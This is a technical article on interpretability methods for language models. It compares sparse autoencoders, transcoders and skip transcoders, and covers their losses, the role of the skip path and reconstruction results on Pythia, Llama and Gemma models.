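# Transcoders and skip transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

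## Sparse dictionaries, MLP layers and how they are measured

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are small networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to make that activity readable. They are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the step-by-step computation inside a neural network. Both express a dense vector of numbers, which means little to a person, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called a dictionary. An SAE reconstructs its input vector, while a transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input.

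In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) went further in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They claimed that transcoder units are easier to explain than SAE units, and that skip transcoders, which add a linear path, also reconstruct better. They therefore recommended that researchers move away from SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP layers. Judging that advice requires knowing what MLP layers do and how reconstruction is measured.

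### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds to that vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

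Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then acts on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector $x$ by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream, and adds the result to the stream. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

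$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The entries of the long middle vector are the layer's neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results.

Neurons look like the natural thing to interpret because $\phi$ acts on each one separately, which makes the neuron axes special in a way that the residual stream's axes are not. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

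### Why single neurons mislead

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns little from knowing that it is active.

The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features (properties of the input that it uses) than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only almost at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were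 rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like a weak activation of its neighbours, but this does little harm if the neighbours are seldom active at the same time.

These were toy networks, and the paper says it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ if the neuron fires on only one feature and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it fires on two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. They also trained models with very sparse activations and still got polysemantic neurons, which persuaded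 them to leave the model unchanged and learn a better set of units after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is that better set of units, or an attempt at it. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D.$$

The first step, the encoder, computes $h$. Each entry of $h$ is one latent, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation. Each latent therefore has an encoder vector (a row of $W_E$) that detects a pattern in the input and a decoder vector (a column of $W_D$) that it adds to the output. Many papers call latents "features", but the term "latent" distinguishes the learned units from the features the model actually uses, since nobody can check directly that the two coincide.

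The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$, pushes most latents to zero. Without the second term, a wide enough network could copy its input and learn nothing of interest. The dictionary needs to be wide because it is meant to have more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

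This loss has no term for what the latents mean or for how the rest of the model uses $x$. Researchers hope that sparsity will make the latents interpretable, but this has to be tested separately.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The penalty above, known as L1, shrinks every active latent, which makes reconstruction worse for no gain in sparsity. Suppose a latent with a unit-length decoder vector should fire with strength $a$ but fires with strength $h$. The loss is $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is smallest at $h = a - \lambda/2$. When $\lambda$ is 1, a latent that should fire at 3.0 fires at 2.5.

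In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and zeroes the rest. This removes the shrinkage and lets researchers fix the number of active latents in advance, which makes comparisons between dictionaries much cleaner. The drawback is that a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one.

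JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, *Jumping Ahead*, 2024) gives each latent its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 2.0 stays at 2.0. The loss penalises the number of active latents, which can vary from token to token. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one (a "straight-through estimator").

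All three functions work in both transcoders and SAEs, so a fair comparison must use the same one for both. Paulo and colleagues used TopK throughout, with $k$ from 32 to 128.

### Where the dictionary sits

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons inside an MLP layer, but later work has mostly moved to other sites. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, trained on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream after the MLP. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adds skip transcoders for every layer.

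An SAE on an MLP layer's output describes what that layer contributes, while an SAE on the residual stream describes everything the model has accumulated up to that point. A transcoder belongs to one component, usually an MLP layer, so it is most naturally compared with an SAE on that layer's output, as Paulo and colleagues do. But someone who wants to detect a concept or change a model's behaviour may well use a residual-stream SAE, and a transcoder that outperforms an MLP-output SAE will not necessarily outperform a residual-stream one.

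### Sparsity, error and damage to the model

Three numbers recur in this literature. L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|_2^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

Some papers, including *Beyond SAEs* (2026), report $R^2$ (1 minus FVU) instead. For a transcoder, the MLP layer's true output replaces $x_n$.

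Suppose three tokens have the activations (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). Their mean is (2, 2), and the squared distances from it are 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 12. A dictionary that outputs (3, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 3) has a squared error of 1 on each token, or 3 in total, so its FVU is 3/12, or 0.25. A dictionary that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1. FVU can also exceed 1: a dictionary that always outputs zero has an FVU of 36/12, or 3.

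FVU treats all errors alike, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. Loss increase depends only on how errors affect those predictions. To measure it, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace the real activation with the dictionary's output, let the later layers run as usual, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. An error in a direction that no later layer uses does not increase the loss.

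Loss increases at different sites are not directly comparable. Lieberum and colleagues found consistently higher loss increases for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP-output SAEs, although FVU was roughly the same at both sites, and McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. This is probably because an MLP layer's output is typically a small fraction of the stream, so replacing it leaves the rest intact, while a residual-stream SAE replaces the whole stream at that position. If the MLP output has a variance of 1 and the stream a variance of 100, an FVU of 0.2 corresponds to a squared error of 0.2 for the MLP output and 20 for the stream. A transcoder may therefore have a smaller loss increase than a residual-stream SAE only because it replaces a smaller part of the stream.

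Rescaling the increase in loss does not make residual stream and MLP dictionaries comparable. Many papers report "loss recovered", which compares the damage from using the dictionary with the damage from setting the activation to zero. A score of 100% means no damage, and 0% means the dictionary does no better than zeros. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any dictionary there scores well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 3.0. A stream SAE raises the loss to 3.4 and zeroing the stream raises it to 11, so the SAE recovers 95%. An MLP dictionary raises the loss to only 3.02, but zeroing that layer raises it to just 3.10, so the dictionary recovers 80%. The MLP dictionary gets the lower score even though it does less damage. High scores can also hide substantial damage in practice. The largest SAE from Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's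 loss, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

### From reconstruction to tasks

Lower error at the same site and sparsity is weak evidence that one dictionary is better than another. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. The problem also arises with finite dictionaries. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves, with a two-dimensional example, that two dictionaries can have the same L0 and squared error while each preserves information that the other damages. Which one is better depends on what the user wants to read out.

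The main empirical evidence comes from *SAEBench*, a public test suite for which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the residual streams of two small models and scored them on eight metrics. Some metrics are familiar, such as loss recovered and how well a language model can explain the latents. Others are closer to practical uses, such as finding a labelled concept with a few latents, removing dangerous biology knowledge, and changing one fact about a city while leaving its other facts alone. Better reconstruction did not reliably improve scores on these more practical metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents in a nested hierarchy, reconstructed somewhat worse than the best designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity. Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at isolating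 concepts.

Part of that evidence has since weakened. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's evaluations and concluded that two, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, should not be used. In some settings, both scores get worse as an SAE trains. Matryoshka SAEs owed some, but not all, of their lead to these two metrics. The other metrics are more reliable but noisier than people had assumed. On a standard Gemma 2 SAE, scores change when the evaluation is re-run with a new random seed. As a result, a gap between two single runs means little if it is below about 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.016 for automated explanation scores, or 0.008 for the most reliable probing test with five latents. None of the metrics distinguishes similar SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error does. So when better reconstruction doesn't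 improve a task score, the gain may not help with that task, or the metric may be too imprecise to detect it.

In 2025, usefulness on tasks became the test for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple baselines in probing. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than plain linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and the team cut back its basic research on SAEs as a result. Reconstruction had improved for years without giving SAEs a dependable practical advantage. The pattern continued in 2026, when *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* improved the reconstruction of an existing SAE but probe accuracy only went from 93.69% to 93.71%, which is within the noise.

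Dunefsky and colleagues argued for transcoders as a tool for tracing circuits through MLP layers. Paulo and colleagues later claimed that transcoders beat SAEs, based mainly on higher explanation scores and, for skip transcoders, lower reconstruction error. They found that skip transcoders and SAEs performed about equally on sparse probing, ran no circuit experiments, and could not adapt SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept erasure to transcoders. It remains unclear whether the reported gains extend to probing, steering and interventions on circuits, how much reconstruction quality would be lost, and whether the gains would remain in comparisons with baselines stronger than an SAE on the same layer.

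## How transcoders and skip transcoders work

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE: an encoder, a set of sparsely active latents, and a decoder. The training data is different. For every token, researchers record an MLP layer's input vector $x$ and output vector $\text{MLP}(x)$, and they train the transcoder to predict the output from the input.

### From input to output

Dunefsky and colleagues used the simplest version. The encoder computes

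$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

This is the SAE's encoder applied to the layer's input, and TopK or JumpReLU can again take the place of ReLU. The decoder has the same form as before, too:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The loss compares the result with what the real layer produced for the same $x$, and adds the usual sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

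A transcoder is an MLP with one hidden layer, which is wider than the original MLP's and has few units active at a time. Without the sparsity penalty, a transcoder for a ReLU layer could reproduce the layer exactly by copying each neuron into its own latent, but the copy would be as hard to interpret as the original.

Transcoders can't exactly copy the layers of many current models anyway, because those layers are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two different projections of the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly active gated neuron is roughly a product of two linear functions. A transcoder latent is a single linear function of the input whenever it is active, so the transcoder has to approximate a curved function with linear pieces.

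The encoder and decoder vectors of a transcoder latent have the same length, since an MLP layer's input and output are both as wide as the residual stream. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the two vectors are nevertheless in different spaces, because the encoder vector describes a pattern in the layer's input and the decoder vector describes the layer's output. In an SAE the two tend to be similar, because the latent detects and rebuilds the same thing. Lieberum and colleagues therefore initialise each SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder. They also subtract the decoder bias from the SAE's input, which centres the data. They dropped both steps for transcoders, where the decoder bias describes the average output and so should not be subtracted from the input.

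### What each loss rewards

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats SAEs and transcoders as one method with different pairs of input and target. Write $y$ for the layer's output and $\sigma$ for the activation function. The reconstruction terms are then

$$\text{SAE on the output:}\quad \|y - W_D\,\sigma(W_E\,y + b_E) - b_D\|_2^2$$

$$\text{Transcoder:}\quad \|y - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2$$

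The SAE and the transcoder are both trained to reproduce the output $y$, but the SAE's encoder receives $y$ itself, while the transcoder's encoder receives the input $x$. The SAE loss rewards any sparse description of $y$, regardless of how $y$ was produced. To achieve a low loss, a transcoder must also learn which conditions in the input lead to which parts of the output.

Suppose a layer computes $y = |x_1|\,v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction. An SAE on the output needs one latent, which fires whenever $v$ is present. A transcoder needs two latents that both write $v$, one computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and the other $\text{ReLU}(-x_1)$. Only one is active at a time, so L0 is no higher than for the SAE. The transcoder separates the two causes of $v$, which the SAE cannot do because the output is the same for $x_1$ and $-x_1$. Tracing a circuit requires this distinction, but the SAE's single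 latent is preferable for detecting $v$.

An SAE trained on the layer's input learns to reconstruct all of $x$, including whatever the layer ignores. A transcoder's loss doesn't fall when it represents an input property that has no effect on the layer's output. It may therefore have no latent for a concept that is present in the residual stream if the layer doesn't use that concept.

The transcoder's training problem also looks harder. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes this argument about a test model with MLP layers built to be sparse, so the true dictionary is known. The SAE gets its target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it, while the transcoder must learn both the patterns that switch units on and the vectors those units write. With dictionaries of 8,192 latents, the same size as the true one, the transcoder still beat the SAE on every metric in every configuration, even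 when its architecture could not represent the layer exactly. This is good evidence that the layer's input helps in finding the right units when the layer consists of sparse units, which may not be true of an ordinary MLP layer.

### Where the idea came from

Two groups tried the idea around the start of 2024, but neither pursued it far. "Predicting Future Activations", an informal note by Templeton, Batson and two colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), describes three variants. The first predicts an MLP layer's neurons after the nonlinearity from their values before it, the second predicts the MLP layer's output from the residual stream, and the third does the same for attention. Both MLP variants gave interpretable units, though the team could not say whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. They liked that the encoder reads from the residual stream and the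 decoder writes to it, which makes circuits through MLP layers much easier to analyse.

The other attempt is in a code library for training SAEs. The forum post announcing the library, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, lists "MLP stretchers" among its experimental options and credits the suggestion to Max Li. The idea was that features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so one could stretch a layer into a wider, sparser one and look at its neurons. The results "seemed decent", and the library's developers moved on. This post is probably the older of the two, since another post dated 21 December 2023 links to it. Dunefsky and colleagues, who describe the idea as proposed but not explored, carried out the first real evaluation later in 2024.

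### The skip path

Paulo and colleagues added one term in 2025. Their skip transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ is a square matrix as wide as the residual stream. It applies in full to every token, whichever latents are active, and does not count towards L0. McDougall and colleagues credit the approach to Dunefsky and colleagues, whose formula has no $W_{\text{skip}}$ term.

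Training starts with $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the mean of the layer's outputs. The skip transcoder therefore initially outputs this mean for every input, so its FVU is exactly 1 and any later improvement comes from what it has learned about $x$. The decoder and skip matrix change first, because the encoder's gradient passes through the decoder and is zero while the decoder is zero. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses nearly the same setup but also allows $b_{\text{dec}}$ to start at the geometric median of the outputs, which is less sensitive to outliers than the mean.

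If no latent ever fired, the best $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ would be those of an ordinary linear regression of the layer's output on its input. If $W_{\text{skip}}$ stayed at zero, the result would be a plain transcoder. A well-trained skip transcoder should therefore have no more error on its training data than either of these, with the same number of latents and the same $k$. The next section covers the evidence on how much the skip connection improves reconstruction in practice, and whether this makes up for the cases where plain transcoders reconstruct worse than SAEs.

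### Why a few latents cannot stand in for a linear map

The reason to expect a large improvement has to do with rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can produce output. Take an input $x$ and let $S$ be the set of latents active on it, at most $k$ of them. Write $e_i$ for the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder vector. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the same latents stay active, a plain transcoder's output changes by

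$$\Big(\sum_{i \in S} d_i\,e_i^{\top}\Big)\,\delta.$$

Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, so the sum has rank at most $k$. Any change in the input orthogonal to all $k$ encoder vectors has no effect.

The real layer responds to far more. For the ungated layer described earlier, $y = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$, the corresponding matrix is

$$W_{\text{out}}\;\text{diag}\big(\phi'(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)\;W_{\text{in}}.$$

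This is also a sum of rank-one terms, with one for each neuron whose slope $\phi'$ isn't zero, which is nearly all of them if the nonlinearity is smooth. In a model with a 2,560-dimensional stream and 10,240 neurons per layer, a layer's local map will usually have full rank, 2,560, although some directions matter much more than others. A transcoder with 64 active latents has a local map of rank 64 at most, so small input changes along at least 2,496 directions don't affect its output.

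This does not set a strict minimum on the reconstruction error, because the active set changes from token to token and a transcoder can get the right output at a given point without having the right slope there. With unlimited latents, it could store an answer for every input. But the number is limited, so if part of what the layer does is roughly linear, such as shrinking or rotating the whole stream vector, a plain transcoder must use active latents for that part on every token.

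With the skip path, the local map becomes $W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i \in S} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$, which can have full rank. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same for every input, so any variation in the map between inputs must still come from the latents. If two inputs each have $k$ active latents, the difference between their local maps has rank at most $2k$. A skip transcoder can therefore match a layer that is mostly linear with a few corrections, but at low $k$ it cannot match one whose linear behaviour differs greatly between inputs.

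### A worked example

Suppose a layer on a four-dimensional stream computes

$$f(x) = 0.5\,x + (0,0,0,1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1).$$

It halves its input and adds a nonlinear term to the fourth coordinate if the input's first coordinate exceeds 1. At $x = (2, -1, 1, 3)$, the halved input is $(1, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5)$ and the nonlinear term is 1, so the output is $(1, -0.5, 0.5, 2.5)$. The output's squared length is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 7.75$.

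A dictionary with nine latents can use eight of them for the halving, one for the positive side and one for the negative side of each coordinate, because ReLU passes only positive values. The ninth computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. Five of the nine are active on this input.

| Active latent | Activation | What it writes | Squared error if it is the only one allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ positive | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6.75 |
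| $x_2$ negative | 1 | (0, −0.5, 0, 0) | 7.50 |
| $x_3$ positive | 1 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 7.50 |
| $x_4$ positive | 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1.5) | 2.50 |
| $x_1$ above 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3.75 |

With one latent allowed and no skip path, the best choice is the latent for $x_4$, which leaves a squared error of 2.5 out of 7.75. TopK would also pick this latent, since it has the largest activation. The reconstruction then captures part of the halving but misses the condition on $x_1$, which is the only nonlinear part of the layer. An exact reconstruction without the skip path needs all five latents. With a skip path, $W_{\text{skip}}$ can be half the identity matrix, which does all the halving, so the latent for "$x_1$ above 1" is enough to bring the error to zero. On inputs where $x_1$ is below 1, no latents are needed.

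The example makes the plain transcoder look worse than it would be after training, because it fixes the decoder vectors, which training could adjust. If the latent for $x_4$ wrote one third of $(1, -0.5, 0.5, 2.5)$ per unit of activation, it would reproduce this output exactly. But it would then be wrong for $x = (0, 0, 0, 3)$, where the output should be $(0, 0, 0, 1.5)$. Training would settle on the compromise with the lowest average error on real text, and the resulting latents would partly summarize which inputs tend to occur together.

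### What the skip path does to the latents

McDougall and colleagues expect the skip path to make latents cleaner. They argue that $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles whatever the layer passes on linearly, including features spread over several layers, which leaves the decoder free to represent new or nonlinear structure. The worked example fits this argument, but functions do not always divide neatly into a linear part and a remainder.

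The earlier layer that computes $|x_1|\,v$ needs two latents in a plain transcoder but only one in a skip transcoder, because $|x_1| = x_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x_1)$. The skip path writes $x_1 v$, and a latent that fires when $x_1$ is negative writes $-2x_1 v$. At $x_1 = -3$, the skip path contributes $-3v$ and the latent contributes $6v$, which gives the correct total of $3v$. This solution is sparser, but when the latent fires it writes twice as much as the layer does, and half of that cancels the skip path's contribution. Switching the latent off at this input therefore leaves $-3v$, whereas switching off the active latent in the two-latent version leaves zero. The choice of latent is also arbitrary, since $|x_1| = -x_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ works just as well. We can't tell from the formula how often trained skip transcoders contain such arrangements, but the decoder vector of a skip transcoder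 latent describes a departure from $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, which isn't always the same as what the layer adds to the residual stream.

The extra matrix, $W_{\text{skip}}$, adds $d_{\text{model}}^2$ parameters per layer, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. For a width of 2,560, that is about 6.6 million. A transcoder with 16,384 latents has about 84 million weights in its encoder and decoder, so the skip path adds 8%. With 262,144 latents, it adds only half a percent. But all of $W_{\text{skip}}$ is used on every token, while the encoder and decoder vectors of 64 active latents contain only about 330,000 numbers, a twentieth as many. Explanations of the latents don't cover this dense part. Paulo and colleagues left analyzing it for later, but suggested that a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions ranked by strength,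 might help.

### Where a transcoder reads and writes in Gemma models

So far "the input to the MLP" has meant the residual stream, but most transformers normalise the stream before it enters the MLP layer. Gemma models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Ignoring the gain, $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ and $(30, 40, 0, 0)$ both become $(1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$, so the length of the stream vector is lost.

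Lieberum and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 transcoders on the vector just after this normalisation, and McDougall and colleagues chose the same input point for Gemma 3, so the transcoder gets the same information as the MLP layer. In the Gemma 2 release, the gain is folded into the MLP layer's input weights. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, but the transcoder needs activations without the gain. Activations from a model loaded in the ordinary way would make the wrong latents fire, so Lieberum and colleagues supply code that loads the model with the folding applied.

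The transcoder's output point is less obvious, because Gemma 2 also applies an RMSNorm after each MLP layer, before adding the result to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues train their MLP-output SAEs on the vector after this RMSNorm. They describe the transcoder training as identical apart from the two encoder changes mentioned above, which implies the same output point. In that case, a Gemma 2 transcoder imitates both the MLP layer and the RMSNorm after it, and its decoder vectors are in the units of the residual stream. An SAE trained on the raw MLP output would reconstruct a different vector, so the two would not be directly comparable.

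In most models, the MLP layer reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. The Pythia models, two of which Dunefsky and colleagues used, run attention and the MLP layer in parallel, so a transcoder for these models has to read the residual stream from before attention.

### Turning a skip transcoder into a model of the stream

A transcoder predicts what a layer adds to the stream, while many tools and benchmarks expect a dictionary that produces the stream itself. With a skip path the conversion takes one step. If normalisation plays no part, the stream after the layer is $x + \text{MLP}(x)$, and adding $x$ to the skip transcoder's output gives

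$$x + f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. So adding $I$ to $W_{\text{skip}}$ produces a "residual stream transcoder", which predicts the stream after the layer from the stream before it, with no further training and the same latents.

If the skip path reads the normalised vector, adding a fixed matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ cannot restore the residual stream, because RMSNorm divides each token's vector by a different factor. The code then has to add the original stream vector separately, which is easy but requires more than a change to $W_{\text{skip}}$.

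The conversion changes the FVU but not the error vector. In the earlier example, where the stream has 100 times the variance of the MLP output, an FVU of 0.2 against the MLP output becomes about 0.002 against the stream. Even with every latent switched off, a transcoder that passes the stream through and adds the mean MLP output would have an FVU of about 0.01. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct the whole stream from its latents, so its FVU is not fairly comparable to that of a residual stream transcoder.

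### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all layers at once. Each latent reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compute the latents at layer $\ell$ as $a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$ and predict that layer's MLP output from the latents of all layers up to and including it: $$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$ They train all layers together on the summed reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, one CLT latent can replace a chain of single-layer latents, which makes circuits shorter. But a CLT needs many more decoders. For 17 MLP layers it has 153 decoder matrices where single-layer transcoders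 would have 17, and McDougall and colleagues released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Some of their CLTs have skip paths, each of which runs only from a layer's input to that same layer's output. TopK normally keeps a fixed number of latents in each layer, while *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes only the total across layers, so a layer can use more latents on tokens where it needs them.

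## Reconstruction error with and without the skip connection

Adding a skip path can't raise a well-trained transcoder's error on its training data, but we can't tell from theory how much it helps on real layers, or whether a skip transcoder reconstructs better than an SAE. Measurements so far favour the skip path, but they conflict on how plain transcoders compare with SAEs.

### Early results for plain transcoders

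Dunefsky and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2024, on GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B. For each model they trained several transcoders and several MLP-output SAEs with different sparsity penalties, and plotted the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text against L0. The transcoder curve was level with or below the SAE curve on all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size.

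The SAEs were at a disadvantage, though, because the team saved compute by choosing one learning rate for all the models from a sweep on transcoders alone. They tuned the sparsity penalty separately for each, but they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have performed best. The result is decent evidence that switching to transcoders doesn't worsen reconstruction, and weaker evidence that it improves it.

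Later that year Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs did at the same L0. They listed four possible reasons but didn't test any of them. Transcoders might work less well on larger models or with gated MLP layers. JumpReLU might help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. One of the two groups might have a bug in its code. Finally, some other training detail might matter, since Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and no method for preventing dead latents (latents that never fire).

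### Skip transcoders against SAEs

In 2025 Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M. They compared only SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The training data was 8 billion tokens, from the Pile for the Pythia models and from RedPajama v2 for Llama and Gemma. They trained all the dictionaries to minimise squared error on the MLP output, with no extra loss terms, and used TopK to set the number of active latents to 32, 64 or 128. They measured the loss increase on 500,000 tokens of web text using SAEBench's code.

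| Model | Latents | k | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did the least damage in every row. On Pythia 160M, a skip transcoder with 32 active latents did slightly less damage than an SAE with 64. The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE at both sparsity levels. Pythia 160M is a small model with ungated MLP layers, and these dictionaries used TopK, so model size, gating and JumpReLU can't fully explain what Lieberum and colleagues saw on Gemma.

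The plain transcoder's loss increase rose from 1.23% to 1.46% when $k$ doubled. One of these figures looks wrong, because a transcoder with more active latents should do at least as well. Either one of the runs trained badly or the measurement is noisy, and the loss figures have no error bars. The comparison at $k = 32$, where the plain transcoder trails the SAE by 0.13 points, is probably the better guide to the gap between them.

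This table gives the percentage of the MLP output's variance that each dictionary explains at individual layers of Pythia 160M. These results can be used to separate the effect of the transcoder's task from that of the skip path.

| Layer | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 82.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| 4 | 75.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 |
| 6 | 81.0 | 77.8 | 86.5 |
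| 8 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| 10 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 88.8 |

On the one model where Paulo and colleagues trained all three designs, the skip transcoder's entire lead over the SAE comes from the skip path. From layer 2 onwards, the plain transcoder scores between 1.6 and 3.2 points lower than the SAE, and adding the skip path raises its score by between 4.4 and 13.1 points. At layer 4, the skip path removes about half of the plain transcoder's remaining error.

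The title's claim that "Transcoders beat sparse autoencoders" holds for plain transcoders on explanation scores, but on reconstruction it holds only for skip transcoders, which add a dense linear map.

### How weak the Gemma baseline was

The gap is much larger on Gemma 2 2B. At the four layers that Paulo and colleagues report, the SAE explains 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance and the skip transcoder 67.1% to 81.7%. This gap may overstate the skip transcoder's advantage, because the SAE does remarkably badly even though it receives the MLP output as its input. The same recipe gave SAEs that explained 76% to 88% of the variance on Pythia 160M after the first layer, and 58% to 74% on Llama 3.2 1B.

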